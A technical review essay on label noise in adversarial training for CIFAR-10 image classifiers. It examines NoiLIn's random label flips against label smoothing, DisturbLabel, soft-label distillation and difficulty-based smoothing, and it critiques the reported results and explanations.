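The experiment with extra data is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by another classifier, to CIFAR-10 and trained a Wide ResNet with NoiLIn. The network reached 91.11% natural and 59.91% AutoAttack accuracy, against 89.69% and 59.53% for an earlier model trained with the same images. But the earlier model used TRADES, while theirs used standard PGD training, according to their released code. Their batches also had three CIFAR-10 images for every seven extra ones, while the earlier model's had equal numbers of each.

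Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of both differences in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. With the same extra images and network size, and equal numbers of original and extra images in each batch, standard PGD training without flips reached 90.93% natural and 58.41% robust accuracy. Changing the ratio to 3:7 raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points, to about 59.4%. NoiLIn's flips, its different learning-rate schedule and chance together account for the remaining gain of roughly half a point. Almost all of the apparent gain in natural accuracy comes from using standard PGD training instead of TRADES.

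### DisturbLabel and label smoothing

Flipping correct labels to prevent overfitting is older than NoiLIn. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did it in standard training. In every batch, the method selects each image with probability α and gives it a label drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes and α = 10%, about 9% of the labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a small network's error from 22.5% to 20.3%. Dropout, the standard remedy, which randomly switches off parts of the network, lowered it slightly more. The gain from DisturbLabel was much larger when data were scarce. With only 600 handwritten digits to train on, error fell from 10.9% to 6.4%.

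DisturbLabel, the 2016 method, worked best with a noise rate α of 10% or 20%, and accuracy suffered at 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training needs noise rates of 40% or more to suppress robust overfitting. NoiLIn extends DisturbLabel to adversarial training and raises the noise rate as overfitting appears.

Random flips have a close relative in label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small fixed weight in the target. Take ten classes and η = 0.1, with flips spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. If the model gives class j the probability pⱼ and the true class is y, the average loss over the flips is

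$$0.9\,(-\ln p_y)+\sum_{j\ne y}\frac{0.1}{9}\,(-\ln p_j).$$

This is exactly the loss for a smoothed label with weight 0.9 on the true class and about 0.011 on each of the others. The average gradient is also the same if both cases use the same altered image.

Label smoothing and random flips differ in their individual updates. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly. With label smoothing, the loss is 0.58 every time. With random flips, it is 0.22 nine times out of ten and 3.81 otherwise.

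Zhang and colleagues tested whether this randomness matters by training ResNet-18 with smoothed labels. In one version, the amount of smoothing followed NoiLIn's schedule.

| Labels | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.09 | 43.30 | 4.79 |
| Smoothed by 0.1, fitting only | 48.60 | 43.44 | 5.16 |
| Smoothed by 0.1, search and fitting | 48.44 | 44.59 | 3.85 |
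| Smoothed on NoiLIn's schedule | 48.68 | 45.23 | 3.45 |
| Flipped at random (NoiLIn) | 48.74 | 47.93 | 0.81 |

Label smoothing left most of the overfitting in place, even when it followed NoiLIn's schedule, so the randomness of the label flips clearly matters at the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, scheduled smoothing and NoiLIn differ by only 0.06 points. NoiLIn's small gain over early stopping on ResNet-18 may therefore come from the average effect of the flips, which smoothing can reproduce.

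Smoothing also did little to reduce overfitting in other experiments. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it reduced the fall from 5.90 to 4.63 points. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tried five levels of smoothing on ResNet-18, and robust accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack changed by less than a point. In standard training, Xie and colleagues had already found that soft labels with the same average as their random flips gave nearly the same accuracy as unchanged labels, whereas the flips improved accuracy.

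### Pair flipping and hidden gradients

NoiLIn's results with pair flipping depend heavily on the attack. At the last checkpoint, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 56.27% under the C&W attack, 11 points more than with standard training. The C&W attack is designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes above the true class's score. Under AutoAttack, the same checkpoint scored 46.59%, so the C&W score overstated its robustness by nearly 10 points.

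Zhang and colleagues trace this to small logit margins, the difference between the model's score for the true class and its highest score for any other class. A model that matches the label frequencies under 30% pair flipping gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the adjacent class 0.3, so the margin is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Under symmetric flipping at the same rate, the margin is about 3.0. They argue that small margins bring the attack's loss close to zero, where its gradient vanishes.

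The printed formula for the attack does not quite support this explanation. It sets the loss to zero for every correctly classified image, whatever the margin, so it would disable the attack on any model. Another possibility is that the C&W attack keeps targeting the adjacent class, whose score stays a nearly constant distance behind the true one, and misses other classes that are easier to reach. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a similar illusion of robustness, in which training with smoothed labels defeated most gradient-based attacks.

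Symmetric flipping produces a milder version. NoiLIn's gain at the best checkpoint on ResNet-18 is 1.68 points under C&W but only 0.65 under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues also chose the best ResNet-18 checkpoints by their AutoAttack accuracy on the test images, which makes all the best-checkpoint scores slightly too high. The bias may favour NoiLIn, because its robust accuracy stays near its peak for longer, so more of its checkpoints could get a high score by chance. The effect is probably a few tenths of a point at most, but the gain is only 0.65 points. The last-checkpoint results do not have this problem.

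Some of the printed gaps between checkpoints are wrong. The fall from 49.53% to 45.12% for standard training under C&W is 4.41 points, but the paper gives 4.71. For TRADES with NoiLIn, the fall from 53.14% to 50.16% is 2.98 points, but the paper gives 2.88. These errors do not affect the conclusions.

### Later records

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, as of April 2026, does not include NoiLIn. Its top model has 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, the latter almost 18 points higher than that of TRADES-AWP with NoiLIn. The top model uses a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

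Progress without additional images has been much slower, and the best such model on the leaderboard scores 58.09%. Another such model, with the same Wide ResNet design as TRADES-AWP with NoiLIn, reaches 88.71% natural and 57.81% robust accuracy. It improves on NoiLIn's best result by about 2 points in each, using a different strategy for augmenting the training images.

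## When label noise causes overfitting and when it prevents it

NoiLIn adds wrong labels to reduce robust overfitting. Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that wrong labels cause robust overfitting, even on a clean data set. (This is not the Dong who proposed temporal ensembling.) Both claims can be true because the two papers use the term "label noise" differently, and the effect of a wrong label seems to depend on whether it stays the same during training and on which image has it.

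### Labels that no longer fit the altered image

Adversarial training copies the label of a natural image to its altered version. Dong, Liu and Shang argue that the alteration can make the image more ambiguous. If people would call an altered photograph a dog only 90% of the time, adversarial training still labels it a dog every time. Dong, Liu and Shang count the 10% difference as label noise. Because the attack alters every training image, a slight shift in each one adds up to a lot of noise.

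Formally, the noise is the rate at which assigned labels disagree with labels drawn from the true distribution for each image. Their main theorem puts this rate, for N altered images and with probability at least 1 − δ, at no less than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

q is the average true probability of the assigned label on the natural images, L limits how fast that probability can change, and σₘ and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures. For small ε, the bound rises with the size of the perturbation and the ambiguity of the original images. If the original labels are certain, q is 1 and the bound is never positive, so the theorem gives no guarantee for images such as a photograph that everyone called a dog before the attack.

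Noise in this sense means that the label is overconfident. "Dog" is still the best single label for the altered photograph, whereas NoiLIn replaces good labels with bad ones.

The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment without adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, altered them once with an attack on a robust model, and used standard training on the altered images, which stayed fixed. With a large perturbation, such as 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random Gaussian noise as large as 80/255, which changes pixels without pushing the image towards another class. Robust overfitting also shrank when Dong and colleagues trained only on images that an ensemble of models classified with high confidence.

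They also trained a fairly large network for far longer than usual, with a fixed learning rate. The robust test error rose, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had seen this second fall in standard training, often only when the training set had many wrong labels. The resemblance supports the label-noise account, though it does not exclude other causes.

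Their remedy is to train on better labels. They first train a robust model in the usual way, then use its prediction on each altered image to train a second model. They soften the prediction with a temperature T and mix it with the original label, giving the prediction a weight of λ. If the original label is dog and the softened prediction is 0.6 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.1 for everything else, λ = 0.8 gives a target of 0.68 dog, 0.24 cat and 0.08 for the rest. They choose the T and λ whose targets best fit the labels of altered validation images.

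On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the last. The drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25. With T and λ set by hand to values from earlier work, the drop was still 2.43 points, so its size depends on how the soft labels are set.

In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) get a similar label without training a separate model first. They keep a running average of the current model's predictions on the natural and altered versions of each image, and mix it with the original label. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 47.7% to 51.2% at the best checkpoint and from 40.2% to 50.2% at the last. Temporal ensembling, which also averages past predictions, reached 50.6% and 49.6% in the same comparison, so most of the gain probably comes from the averaging.

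NoiLIn's flips may also work by correcting overconfident labels, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If an altered image has a 10% chance of belonging to another class, spread evenly across the other classes, then flipping 10% of the labels makes their distribution match the true one. Smoothing the labels by 0.1 achieves the same match, yet it left most of the robust overfitting in place in the NoiLIn experiments.

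### Fixed noise and fresh noise

The evidence that wrong labels do harm is strongest when a network memorises them. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarial error rises sharply as the noise rate increases, while natural test error rises much more slowly. Their theorem assumed that the data fall into clusters with one class each. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed that assumption in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*.

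Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If the training set has at least

$$\frac{8N}{\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the noisy labels is open to attack on at least a quarter of inputs. The attacker may move an input by ρ. The proof finds a set of balls that each hold a fair share of the data, and shows that each one is likely to contain a wrong label that an attacker can reach.

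The required number of examples is impractically large for images. For handwritten digits and ρ = 0.2, it exceeds 10⁷⁸⁴, yet the effect appears with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no general theorem can lower the requirement much, because for some data a classifier can isolate each wrong label in a tiny region and stay robust almost everywhere else. The damage in practice must therefore come partly from how neural networks fit wrong labels.

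The effect of label noise also depends on which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, while random flips at the same rate reduced robustness more. The annotators mostly mislabelled unusual images, which have few neighbours for the error to affect.

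All of this concerns classifiers that fit every training label, which is impossible when the labels keep changing. Label noise may therefore both cause and prevent overfitting because networks can memorise fixed noise, making them less robust, while noise that keeps changing cannot be memorised and interferes with memorisation in general. These papers do not test this interpretation directly.

When 40% of the training labels are flipped once and then kept fixed, a large enough network can bring its training loss to zero by memorising each wrong label. If the flips are redrawn every epoch, memorising one epoch's wrong labels doesn't help in the next. With 40% symmetric flips over ten classes, the network can then do no better than give the true class a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class about 0.044, so its average loss stays at 1.55 however long it trains.

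A smoothed label, by contrast, is fixed, so the network can match it image by image until the gradient vanishes.

The available numbers are consistent with fixed label flips causing more overfitting than fresh ones. In the *Nrat* experiments, standard PGD adversarial training with 40% fixed flips lost 17.7 points of AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, while NoiLIn, which uses fresh flips, lost 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because the *Nrat* runs lasted longer and NoiLIn's noise rate changes during training. A proper test would vary only whether the flips are fixed or fresh. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 under both conditions, with fixed flips of up to 50% and fresh flips of up to 30%, but plotted the results in separate figures.

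Dong, Liu and Shang also nearly eliminated robust overfitting using labels from a model that no longer changes, so fresh noise isn't the only way to prevent memorisation.

### NoiLIn on labels that are already noisy

Zhang and colleagues also tried NoiLIn on training sets with wrong labels. They flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels once, and NoiLIn did better than standard PGD training at every rate. They published only the curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

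The result fits the idea that fresh flips interfere with the memorisation of fixed ones, but fresh flips do not correct the wrong labels. If an image of a dog has the fixed label "frog" and the fresh noise rate is 60%, its label in any epoch is "frog" with probability 0.4 and "dog" with probability about 0.07, so "frog" is still by far the most common target. Only similar images with correct labels can move the prediction back towards "dog".

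Zhang and colleagues did not compare NoiLIn with a label-cleaning method in this experiment, so it does not show that adding noise is better than finding and removing it. NoiLIn also needs a clean validation set, which someone with noisy training data might prefer to use in other ways.

### Explaining the effect of random flips

Zhang and colleagues support their own explanation, that flips make the training data more varied, with an argument based on the squared error. If y is the true label, ỹ the flipped one and x̃ the altered image, then

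$$\|f(\tilde{x})-\tilde{y}\|^2=\|(f(\tilde{x})-\tilde{y}+y)-y\|^2.$$

They treat the expression in brackets as the network's output on some other image. Training on the wrong label then amounts to training on a new image with the right label, as in data augmentation.

The equation is correct, but the step to a new image does not work if the outputs are probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives the true class 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the label flips. The expression in brackets is then (1.8, −0.8), which no image can produce. The paper instead uses the image whose output comes closest, which here is (1, 0). The squared error on that image is 0, whereas the error with the flipped label was 1.28, so the new image does not push the network away from the true class as the flipped label did. Zhang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that they can explain the benefit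 only intuitively.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that fresh label flips can help in a much simpler setting. Each input has two patches. One contains the signal yμ, where y is the class, +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed vector. The other contains random noise unrelated to the class. The inputs have so many dimensions that the noise patch identifies each training example, so a network can fit the training set by memorising the noise without learning the signal. All the original labels are correct, as in NoiLIn.

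At every step t, the algorithm flips each label with probability p and then takes an ordinary gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\Big(1+e^{-s_i^{(t)}y_i f(x_i)}\Big),$$

where s is −1 for a flipped label and +1 otherwise. When the signal is weak compared with the noise, Huang and colleagues prove two contrasting results, each with high probability:

- Without flips, gradient descent can make the training loss as small as desired, but the test error is at least 0.24.
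- With flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. This vanishes when the number of dimensions d is much larger than n².

A rough calculation shows why the flips restrain memorisation. Let the network's score in favour of the correct label be z = y·f(x). Training on a correct label raises z, but by less as z grows, while training on a flipped label lowers z by more as z grows. On average, the two effects balance at z = ln((1 − p)/p), or about 2.2 for p = 0.1. Memorising a fingerprint strongly enough to push z past this point raises the average loss. But the signal appears in every image, and training continues to strengthen it because the loss never vanishes.

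Label smoothing gives the same average push as flipping labels, so this calculation cannot explain why flipping beat smoothing in the NoiLIn experiments. The theorems cannot explain it either, because they only compare flipping labels with not flipping them.

Other differences from NoiLIn are larger. The theorems cover a two-layer network with no adversary, and they require p to be below a small constant, while NoiLIn flips up to 60% of labels. The proof makes it plausible that fresh flips prevent memorisation of correctly labelled images, but does not establish that they do so in adversarial training.

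### Images that the network cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) suggest that when the labels are correct, an adversarially trained network memorises a specific group of images. They trained 60 robust ResNet-18 models, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and tested each model at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under a PGD-10 attack.

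The group depends on the network and the attack. It had 8,979 images for a smaller network and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. For ResNet-18, it shrank to 642 images at ε = 4/255 and to 38 at ε = 2/255. So these are images that a given network cannot classify robustly by any general pattern, rather than simply mislabelled ones. Larger perturbations create more of them, which fits the worse overfitting that Zhang and colleagues saw at larger ε.

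To test whether the labels of these images teach the network anything, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels at random and ran standard PGD adversarial training. During training, the network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the images with shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. However, shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage.

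This result complicates the distinction between fixed and fresh noise. The shuffled labels were fixed and the network memorised them, yet robust overfitting was no worse than before. For these images, a correct label was as bad for robustness as a random one. Dong, Liu and Shang similarly hold that a correct label can act as noise once the attack has altered the image, but here the mismatch between label and image also depends on what the network can learn.

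Lee and Chung's experiments with soft labels support this. They trained networks on the predictions of two robust teacher models, one very confident on the unlearnable images and the other uncertain. With the confident teacher, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points across five training methods, compared with 0.53 points with the uncertain one, even though the confident teacher was the more robust model. Soft labels seem to help mainly because they don't train the network to give a confident answer on images where it has no good way to reach one.

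Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. They ranked images by how often the model misclassified them during training. The model's robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images was 0% when it trained without them and up to 100% when it trained with them, a clear sign of memorisation. Giving these images random labels again left robust test accuracy about the same, though natural accuracy fell.

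Their remedy is to smooth each image's label in proportion to its difficulty, with the easiest image keeping its full label. They compared this with spreading the same total smoothing evenly across all images, and with removing the hardest 10% of images. The robust accuracies below are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under a strong adaptive attack.

| Change to standard PGD training | Natural | Robust |
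|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

The same amount of smoothing added 0.2 points when spread evenly and 2.2 points when concentrated on hard images. This may be another reason uniform label smoothing did so little in the NoiLIn experiments.

NoiLIn also flips labels uniformly. At a noise rate of 30%, it flips about 15,000 labels per epoch. Only about 1,600 of those would be on Lee and Chung's unlearnable images, and about 6,600 would be on images that all 60 models classify correctly under attack, so much of the noise is wasted on useful labels. Uniform flips may still work because an easy image has many correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh an occasional wrong label, while a hard image has few.

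Flipping mainly the labels of hard images might therefore prevent memorisation at a lower overall noise rate. Hyungyu Lee and colleagues compute their difficulty scores before the first cut in the learning rate, so the scores would be ready when robust overfitting usually begins. The flips would have to be redrawn during training, since both 2026 papers found that fixed random labels on hard images leave robust accuracy roughly unchanged.
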